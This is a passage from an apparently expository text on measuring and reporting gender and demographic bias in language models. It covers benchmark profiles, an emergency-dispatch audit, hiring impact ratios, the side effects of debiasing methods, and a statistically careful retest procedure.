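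Across 7,959 responses, the model chose the stereotyped option 61.5% of the time and endorsed the stereotype in its explanation 33.3% of the time. The choice and the explanation disagreed in 34.2% of responses, and in about nine-tenths of these only the choice was stereotyped. The same responses could therefore look much more biased in an audit that reports only the choice rate than in one that reports only the explanation rate. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judges, who matched human labels on only 75.9% of a deliberately difficult sample. But the disagreement rate stayed between 30.2% and 34.4% when the analysis used only unanimous judgments or left out faulty items.

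The profile keeps picking a stereotype separate from endorsing it, but the overall figures don't separate results by topic. Only 20 of the 200 statements are about gender alone. The overall figures also combine tasks with different neutral scores, so there is no clear neutral value to compare the 61.5% rate with. An auditor would have to separate the tasks to show that a model is biased, and also separate the topics to show where it is biased.

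Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, focus on how much a model's answers change with the setting. They gave StereoSet items introductions that varied the country, the year, the style of conversation and whether the observer was similar to the person addressed. The model then chose which of three options most people would consider typical. The full version tests 50 items in 360 settings each, and a shorter one tests 4,229 items with 74 prompts each.

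The result is a Context Sensitivity Fingerprint. It contains the overall rate of stereotyped choices, the average standard deviation of each item's rate across countries, years, styles and observers, and the differences between selected pairs of settings. In the full version, the two models below differed in both their overall rate and their sensitivity to the observer:

| Model | Stereotyped choices | Standard deviation across observers | Change with a dissimilar observer |
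|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.9% | 3.1 points | +0.1 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 70.3% | 12.6 points | +13.3 points |

An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would prefer DeepSeek, but its rate depended much more on the observer. All six models in the full version also chose more stereotypes when the year was 1990 than when it was 2030, and the difference was significant in four. Presenting the statement as gossip raised the rate significantly in five of the six, but in the shorter version it tended to lower the rate in Llama and Mistral models.

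Noise increases the standard deviations, as it does other measures of spread. In the shorter version, each item has 12 prompts per country and 24 per year, and the order of the options also varies between prompts. If random variation between prompts were the only cause, the standard deviation for countries would still be about 1.5 to 1.7 times that for years. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.5 times as large (0.141 against 0.091), so this gap is not evidence that the country matters more than the year. The differences between pairs of settings are safer to interpret because they keep their signs and random errors tend to cancel.

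A fingerprint can show that a model is sensitive to context, but a stable model isn't necessarily unbiased, since one that chose the stereotype every time would have no variation. The overall rate of stereotyped answers doesn't establish whether a model is biased either, because the question is about what most people consider typical. Basu and Chakraborty accept that the answers may reflect knowledge of stereotypes. They recommend choosing a model with low sensitivity to whatever will vary in use, such as location for a global customer service chatbot, but that rule needs a separate limit on the bias itself.

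Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) come closest to reporting a topic profile in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*. They adapted BBQ for the Philippines and calculated a separate score for each of 123 stereotypes about gender and sexual orientation. For the stereotype that women are emotional, scores from single runs ranged from −1 to 1, so they averaged 50 runs. The averages were 0.57 for one model and 0.22 for another.

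These scores keep the topic and the direction, so they can show a bias or a reversal. But the printed profiles list only the five strongest stereotypes for each model and type of question, which leaves out any reversals. Picking the top five of 123 also favors scores that are too high by chance, and averaging over runs removes only part of this error.

### Comparing models with each other

Jeong and colleagues take a different approach and describe how similar two models are. Their comparison has six parts:

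- accuracy on questions that contain enough information to answer
- the bias score
- the distribution of answers
- the cosine distance between the two models' answer counts
- how often an instruction-trained model answers "unknown" where its base version picked a person
- the similarity of the models' internal representations

The paper's main finding is that instruction training mostly teaches models to answer "unknown". On BBQ, which offers that option, many trained models looked close to neutral. On UnQover, a benchmark that offers only two people to choose from, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in smaller models. The internal representations of the base and trained versions remained very similar, with scores above 0.94 out of 1 between matching layers. This is consistent with training that changes answers more than associations, but it is weak evidence that the stereotypes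 survived intact, because gender associations could make up only a small part of a model's representations and change a lot without lowering the scores much.

Counting "unknown" answers separately is useful because BBQ's score for ambiguous questions multiplies the bias among the other answers by those answers' share of the total. A model that answered "unknown" 95% of the time and chose the stereotype the rest of the time would score only 5 out of 100.

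More "unknown" answers don't always mean less bias in the remaining answers. After instruction training, Llama 3.2 3B changed many of its answers about religion to "unknown", but its bias score on ambiguous religion questions rose from 5.77 to 17.93. The percentage of answers that changed also depends on which answers are counted. Jeong and colleagues report that 73.1% of Gemma 2 9B's biased answers about gender changed to "unknown", but according to their counts, 73.1% is the share of all ambiguous gender questions. About 99% of the answers in which the base model had picked a person changed.

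Measuring the similarity between models can help a buyer see whether switching to another model is likely to make much difference, but it can't show whether a model is biased. Two models with the same strong stereotype would look as similar as two unbiased ones. Bias scores do show this, so an auditor should publish them with any measure of similarity.

### The case for a single number

A developer may have to choose among hundreds or thousands of versions of a model, as Lum, Zhang and Bower point out, and nobody can compare that many profiles by eye. A company may also want to set a limit that a model must meet before release, which requires a number. Many of the people who decide whether to use a model won't read a long table, and without an official summary they may remember only the most striking row.

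Economists have faced the same choice when ranking countries. The OECD, an international economic organization, uses composite indexes because they are easier to interpret than many separate indicators. It also warns that readers often misunderstand them when the method isn't clear. *Composite indicators of country performance* adds that these indexes are easy to manipulate. An auditor who can choose between the signed mean and the mean absolute effect after seeing the results can make Model A look unbiased or heavily biased.

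These are good reasons to publish a headline figure, but not to publish it alone. The auditor should choose the summary before testing and match it to the decision. If a limit applies to every topic, the largest effect is the natural choice, provided the estimates are precise enough. With four topics and a limit of 0.3, reducing the standard error from 0.2 to 0.12 cuts the chance of rejecting an unbiased model from 44% to about 5%. The noise-corrected typical effect is better for comparing many models because it uses all the topics.

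A summary score is more reliable when the test covers many conditions. *BiAxisBias* compared ways of estimating a model's average over 360 prompt templates from only 200 responses. Using a single template gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points, while sampling at random from all the templates and statements gave an average error of 1.9 points. Random sampling also reduced the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%. These errors were measured against the benchmark's own average, so they don't show that either method predicts how models behave in use.

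Publishing the results for each topic also lets readers check the average. Jeong and colleagues list an average bias score of 2.69 for the base version of Gemma 3 4B on questions that give enough information to answer. Their full table gives 2.69 for gender, −1.17 for nationality, −2.39 for ethnicity and −20.54 for religion, which average −5.35. The listed average is the gender score, and it has the wrong sign.

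### A table for reporting

The table below uses invented figures to show how an auditor might report results for Model A. For each item, the auditor calculates the probability that the model chooses a man minus the probability that it chooses a woman. The effect is the stereotype contrast, which ranges from −2 to 2. The lean ranges from −1 (always a woman) to 1 (always a man). The intervals assume that the differences calculated for each item have a standard deviation of 0.6 within each set.

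| Topic | Effect | Direction | 95% interval | Lean | Refusals | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home versus career | 0.60 | With the stereotype | 0.29 to 0.91 | 0.10 | 2% | 56 |
| Arts versus science | 0.50 | With the stereotype | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.05 | 3% | 36 |
| Traits | −0.50 | Against the stereotype | −0.94 to −0.06 | −0.20 | 28% | 28 |
| Professions | −0.60 | Against the stereotype | −0.86 to −0.34 | 0.35 | 5% | 80 |

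*Headline figure: a typical effect of 0.52 in either direction, after correction for noise (95% interval about 0.3 to 0.7). Purpose: to compare candidate models for a hiring tool. This figure does not show the direction of bias.*

Refusals could explain the negative effect for traits, but not the one for professions. If the model had followed the stereotype in every answer it refused to give about traits, the effect would have been 0.72 × (−0.50) + 0.28 × 2 = 0.20, in the stereotyped direction. The same calculation for professions gives −0.47, which is still a reversal. The model's lean toward men is a separate concern for professions, because it chooses a man in about two-thirds of its answers, and does so more often for female-typed jobs than for male-typed ones.

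## Stating the findings and retesting after a change to the model

Many readers of an audit see only a sentence or two about its result. When a model's effects differ in direction, an auditor can easily claim more in that space than they measured. The same problem returns after a developer tries to fix the model, because a fix for one topic can also change the effects on others.

### Wording a mixed result

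Suppose an auditor tests a model for gender bias on 80 items about professions, and the results support this finding: *On 80 items about professions, the model showed no clear stereotype in either direction (effect 0.05, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.31). The test did not cover traits, home versus career, or arts versus science.* Reporting that *the model shows no gender bias* would be too broad. The finding includes the interval because the model could still have a stereotype about professions that is about half as strong as the one the invented Model A showed for home versus career.

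A limit on the average can also mislead. Model A's four effects average 0, so the model would pass any limit on the average. *The model meets the company's limit on gender bias* would be true but misleading. A better version is: *The average over four topics is 0, within the limit of 0.1, but every topic has an effect of at least 0.5. Two follow the stereotype and two go against it.*

Recommendations need the same care. If the auditor writes *reduce the model's gender bias*, the developer can't tell which way to push. Suppose the developer retrains Model A on text that counters gender stereotypes, and every effect falls by 0.5. Home versus career drops from 0.60 to 0.10 and arts versus science from 0.50 to 0, which looks like a success. But traits fall from −0.50 to −1.00 and professions from −0.60 to −1.10, so the mean absolute effect is still 0.55. A more useful recommendation gives the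 direction for each topic: *Weaken the stereotypes about home versus career and arts versus science. For professions, weaken the reversed stereotype and the separate lean towards men. Investigate the refusals about traits before changing anything there, because they could explain the negative effect.*

### Eleven models on emergency calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into all of these problems with real models in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority level on a scale that call centers across the United States use, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate danger that requires specialists).

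The researchers wrote 15 pairs of transcripts, five each for religion, gender and race. The transcripts in a pair differ in one cue. For religion, one version mentions Muslim dress or a Muslim name and the other doesn't. For race, one describes the suspect as a Black man and the other gives no race. For gender, the caller, victim or suspect is a woman in one version and a man in the other. Each model rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for 19,800 ratings in all.

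For each model, pair and language, the measure is the difference between the average priorities of the two versions:

$$\Delta=\bar p_{\text{version A}}-\bar p_{\text{version B}}$$

Version A has the religious or racial cue, or the woman. A model's score for a category is the average of |Δ| over the five pairs and two languages, so shifts in opposite directions don't cancel. The table gives the scores for five of the models.

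| Model | Religion | Gender | Race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 | 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.221 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.167 |
| Mistral Large | 0.203 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

DeepSeek had the highest overall score, and its priorities shifted almost twice as much for religion as for race. Mistral had the second-lowest overall score of the eleven models, but its religion score was slightly above the all-model average (0.193). A police force with a limit of 0.1 would accept Mistral if it applied the limit to the overall score, but reject it if it applied the limit to each category. UI-TARS had the third-highest overall score but tied on gender with Llama, the lowest-ranked model. Guey and colleagues reject a single bias score for each model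 because it would hide large differences in how models respond to each kind of cue.

Even the category scores don't show whether a cue raised or lowered a call's priority. Averaged over the models in English, a Muslim cue raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag in a subway station by 0.385 levels. The same kind of cue lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233 levels, mostly because of large drops in a few models. Describing the suspect as a Black man raised the priority by 0.116 levels when the call was about an aggressive drunk outside a bar, but lowered it by 0.220 levels when the caller reported being followed home.

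Bias in either direction can do harm, because a higher priority may send armed officers to a harmless person sooner and a lower one may leave a frightened caller waiting. An instruction to *make the model less likely to escalate calls about Muslims* would address the bias in the abandoned bag call but could make it worse in the monument call.

Averaging over languages hides more differences. The average shift for gender was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin. For race, it was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. The overall averages were nearly equal, at 0.133 and 0.128.

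The choice of calls also affects the verdict. Of the 15 pairs, the six that describe violence in progress had an average shift of 0.015, compared with 0.207 for the other nine, where the right priority was less obvious. A police force that tested only violent calls would therefore have found almost no bias in any of the models. Each category has two violent calls, which lower its score. If DeepSeek's ratings didn't shift at all on the two violent calls about religion, they must have shifted by about 0.61 levels on the other three.

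The evidence supports this statement: *Across five invented calls in two languages, Muslim dress or a Muslim name shifted DeepSeek V3.2's priority by an average of 0.37 levels. The priority rose for an abandoned bag and fell for a man loitering near a monument.* It would therefore be too broad to say *DeepSeek is biased against Muslims*. The longer wording also makes clear that the religion category covers only Muslims.

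The scores make the order of the categories look more certain than it is. The gender pairs compare a woman with a man, while the religion and race pairs compare a cue with no cue, so the scores measure somewhat different things. Guey and colleagues warn against reading the order as proof that models are more biased against one group than another.

Their significance tests also treat the 30 ratings of each transcript as independent. The ratings came from ten versions that differed only in their opening and closing phrases, each run three times at a setting that removes most randomness from the answers. If the repeats were identical, the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large as those used in the tests. The agreement between models is stronger evidence. For example, nine of the eleven models raised the priority of the abandoned bag in English.

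### What developers and employers report

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, summarizes each model's results on the BBQ benchmark in four figures. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% for accuracy and 0.03% for bias on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", and 89.9% and −0.91% on questions that contain the answer. BBQ covers age, race, gender, disability and other categories, but the card doesn't break down its BBQ results by category.

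Anthropic explains that the negative score comes from the model answering "cannot be determined" slightly more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. If all the errors were of this kind, BBQ's usual formula implies that in 1,000 questions, the model missed about 55 answers that would confirm a stereotype and 46 that would contradict one. The errors are therefore nearly balanced overall, but they could lean one way for gender and the other way for race. The evidence supports the finding that the model's errors on BBQ showed little net lean towards or away from stereotypes, but not that the model is unbiased in every category.

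OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias test, a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation". First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, whereas BBQ tests what a model concludes about people in a text, so a good result on one can't substitute for a result on the other.

Hiring audits in New York City measure something different again. Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates needs a recent audit by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The result for a group is its impact ratio:

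$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the group with the highest rate}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

These figures describe selection decisions, not stereotypes, and a good ratio can hide opposite errors. Suppose engineering and nursing jobs each attract the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. The tool selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women for engineering, and the reverse for nursing. An auditor who pools the two jobs would find that the tool selects 30% of each sex, a perfect ratio of 1, even though the ratio within each job is 0.5.

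A low ratio may reflect differences in the applicants' qualifications, so it doesn't prove that the tool stereotypes people. Testing the same résumé with a man's and a woman's name would help separate these explanations, as the paired transcripts do in the dispatch audit. Because associations can be a poor guide to decisions, as Abdullah X found for social class, a test of stereotypes can't replace a test of selection. A ratio near 1 supports the finding that *the tool selected men and women at similar rates from these applicants*, but not the finding that *the tool has no gender stereotypes*.

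Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses, because fairness depends on context. They instead set out procedures for the companies that provide a system and the organizations that deploy it. Under this division of work, a BBQ score from the provider is useful background, but an employer or police force still has to test the system for its own use.

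### When fixing one bias changes others

Researchers often test a method for reducing bias only on the bias it targets. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked at what happened to other biases too. They used ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and the four StereoSet categories. They tried four methods:

- **Logit steering** finds a direction in the model's vectors that separates pairs such as "He is" and "She is", then removes it in the second-to-last layer.
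- **Activation patching** removes the same direction in each of the last five layers.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples.
- **BiasEdit** changes some of the model's weights to make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely.

Each method targeted one category at a time in each model, for a total of 160 fixes. Chand and colleagues then tested every fixed model on all four categories. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5%.

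These percentages don't refer to bias alone. They use StereoSet's combined score, ICAT, which also depends on how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. If *L* is that percentage and *S* is the stereotype score, then

$$\text{ICAT}=L\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 has an ICAT of 72. Suppose a fix reduces *S* to 55 but also reduces *L* to 75. The preference for stereotypes (the distance of *S* from 50) has halved, yet ICAT falls to 67.5. Some of the 31.5% may therefore be cases where the model got worse at language without becoming more biased.

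Judged by the stereotype score alone, only BiasEdit did better than chance. It lowered the score in the targeted category in 72.5% of its 40 runs, compared with 45.0% for prompt debiasing, 42.5% for activation patching and 35.0% for logit steering. A method that changed scores at random would lower them about half the time. BiasEdit's result may overstate how well it works, because Chand and colleagues trained it on StereoSet items from the category it was meant to fix. They also counted any decrease as a success, so a drop from 50 to 40 would count even though it turns a neutral model into one that favors anti-stereotypes.

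Fixes aimed at one category sometimes reduced bias in others and sometimes increased it. Religion had both the largest reductions and the largest increases when it wasn't the target. But it has only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for race, which has 976. BiasEdit produced the three largest improvements in untargeted categories, but in one of those cases the model's preference for meaningful sentences fell by more than 20%.

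Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied a single fix in more detail. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, using direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. They then tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on all of BBQ's questions about transgender people, age, disability, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, class and sexual orientation.

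When they combined ambiguous and clear questions, accuracy rose in every category in all three models. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Separating the two kinds of question revealed some losses:

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
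| Race, ambiguous | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Disability, ambiguous | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Physical appearance, ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Physical appearance, clear | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |

All three losses for physical appearance were statistically significant. Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when researchers split the data. The simpler explanation is that the gains on clear questions outweighed the losses on ambiguous ones.

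Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation also fell by 5.6 points. The paper lists a drop of 2.1 points for Qwen, but its figures for the clear questions and for both kinds combined imply a drop of only about 0.2 points.

Mistral also gave more answers in the required format after training, which could have distorted the comparison. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, the number rose from 757 of 788 to 787. Even if all 30 extra answers were wrong, they would account for only about 3 of the 11 points it lost.

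These results don't show that the models became more stereotyped about appearance. A model loses accuracy on an ambiguous question whenever it picks a person instead of "unknown", whether or not the choice follows a stereotype. The models may simply have become more likely to pick someone, which would also explain why they did better on clear questions. A signed bias score for each category would help settle this.

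### Do shared side effects mean a shared cause?

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the ways a model represents different groups. The mathematics of logit steering shows how this could work. Let **v** be the direction the fix removes and **u** the direction for a second bias, both of length 1. If **h** is the model's vector before the fix and **h′** the vector after it, then

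$$\mathbf h'\cdot\mathbf u=\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf u-(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf v)(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf v)$$

Suppose **h** has a value of 0.5 along **v** and 0.2 along **u**. If the overlap **u** · **v** is 0.2, removing **v** reduces the second bias from 0.2 to 0.1. If the overlap is 0.6, the second bias reverses to −0.1. If it is −0.4, the second bias doubles to 0.4. Removing **v** can therefore reduce, reverse or increase the second bias, depending on the overlap. Comparing the directions for gender, race, religion and profession would show whether more overlap leads to larger side effects.

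Scores in other categories can also change for reasons other than overlap. A fix can damage a model's general language ability, which would lower ICAT in every category. It can also teach a general habit, such as answering "unknown" to ambiguous questions. The BBQ training rewarded models for doing this on gender questions, and the same habit would improve their answers about race even if the two biases had nothing in common. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested in similar formats from the same benchmark, so it is hard to separate what the models learned about content from what they learned about format.

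These side effects between categories also don't show that there are side effects between topics within gender. Both studies report one overall score for gender, with no separate results for traits, home versus career, or arts versus science. StereoSet's profession category can't substitute for those results because it isn't about gender.

Fixing one gender topic could plausibly affect other gender topics more than fixing one category of bias affects other categories, because a method that removes the difference between "he" and "she" acts on every topic that depends on it. But the size and direction of the effect would depend on how much each topic overlaps with what the method removes. Some fixes may not carry over at all. Lutz and colleagues, for example, reversed BERT's stereotype about science and arts but not its broader gender stereotypes. A developer who has fixed the science topic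 therefore can't assume that bias about professions has improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### A retest procedure

After any change to the model, its instructions or its filters, the auditor should repeat the whole test, including topics the developer didn't try to fix:

1. **Fix the test before the change.** Save the items, prompts, settings and scoring code, and set a limit on how much any topic may worsen. Keep the items out of the developer's training data.
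2. **Run the old version twice.** The difference between the runs shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
3. **Run the new version on every topic.** Use the same items and prompts, and record refusals and invalid answers.
4. **Compare the versions item by item.** Report each topic's old effect, new effect and change, with an interval for the change. Check whether the result holds for items that both versions answered.
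5. **Apply the limit to each topic separately.** An improvement in one topic can't make up for a topic that worsens beyond the limit.

If the scoring software has changed, the auditor should retest the old version of the model with the new software instead of relying on its published score. Anthropic updated its BBQ software before testing Mythos 5.1, and the scores for earlier models in the new system card differ slightly from those in previous cards. Readers should therefore compare models using only the scores in the new card.

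If every test uses the same items, developers may learn to fix only those items. A second set that the developers never see would reveal this.

The retest should also include more than one measure. In *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs*, Benosman (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o three tests of racial bias while assigning it 500 different personalities. Each test gave similar results when repeated, with correlations from 0.855 to 1, but the correlations between different tests were below 0.25. These results are preliminary and cover one model, but they suggest that an improvement can be repeatable on one test and not appear on another.

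The limit should apply to the size of a topic's effect, whichever direction it takes. If $\theta_k$ is the effect for topic *k*, its worsening is

$$W_k=|\theta_k^{\text{new}}|-|\theta_k^{\text{old}}|$$

Suppose the signed effect for a topic goes from 0.30 to −0.45. The model now has a stronger bias in the opposite direction, and $W_k$ is 0.15, but a developer might report the 0.75 fall as a large reduction in bias. In the earlier example, where every effect in Model A fell by 0.5, $W_k$ would be 0.50 for both traits and professions, so the fix would fail a limit of 0.1 even though it almost eliminated the other two biases.

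Retesting with the same items makes the comparison much more precise. With 80 items per topic, split evenly between male-typed and female-typed words, and a standard deviation of 0.6 within each set, the change in a topic's effect has a margin of error of about 0.37 if the two tests use separate samples of items. The margin falls to 0.17 if both tests use the same items and the items' old and new results have a correlation of 0.8.

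That is still too wide to enforce a limit of 0.1. If a topic has a clear bias that hasn't changed, the auditor would need about 360 items for an 80% chance of confirming, at the 5% level, that the bias hasn't worsened by more than the limit. With that many items for each of four independent topics, the chance of confirming all four would be only 41%. Raising that chance to about 81% would take about 620 items per topic, or 160 if the limit were 0.2. If the interval for a topic extends past the limit, the auditor should report that the test could not rule out worsening beyond the limit, rather than that the topic did not get worse.
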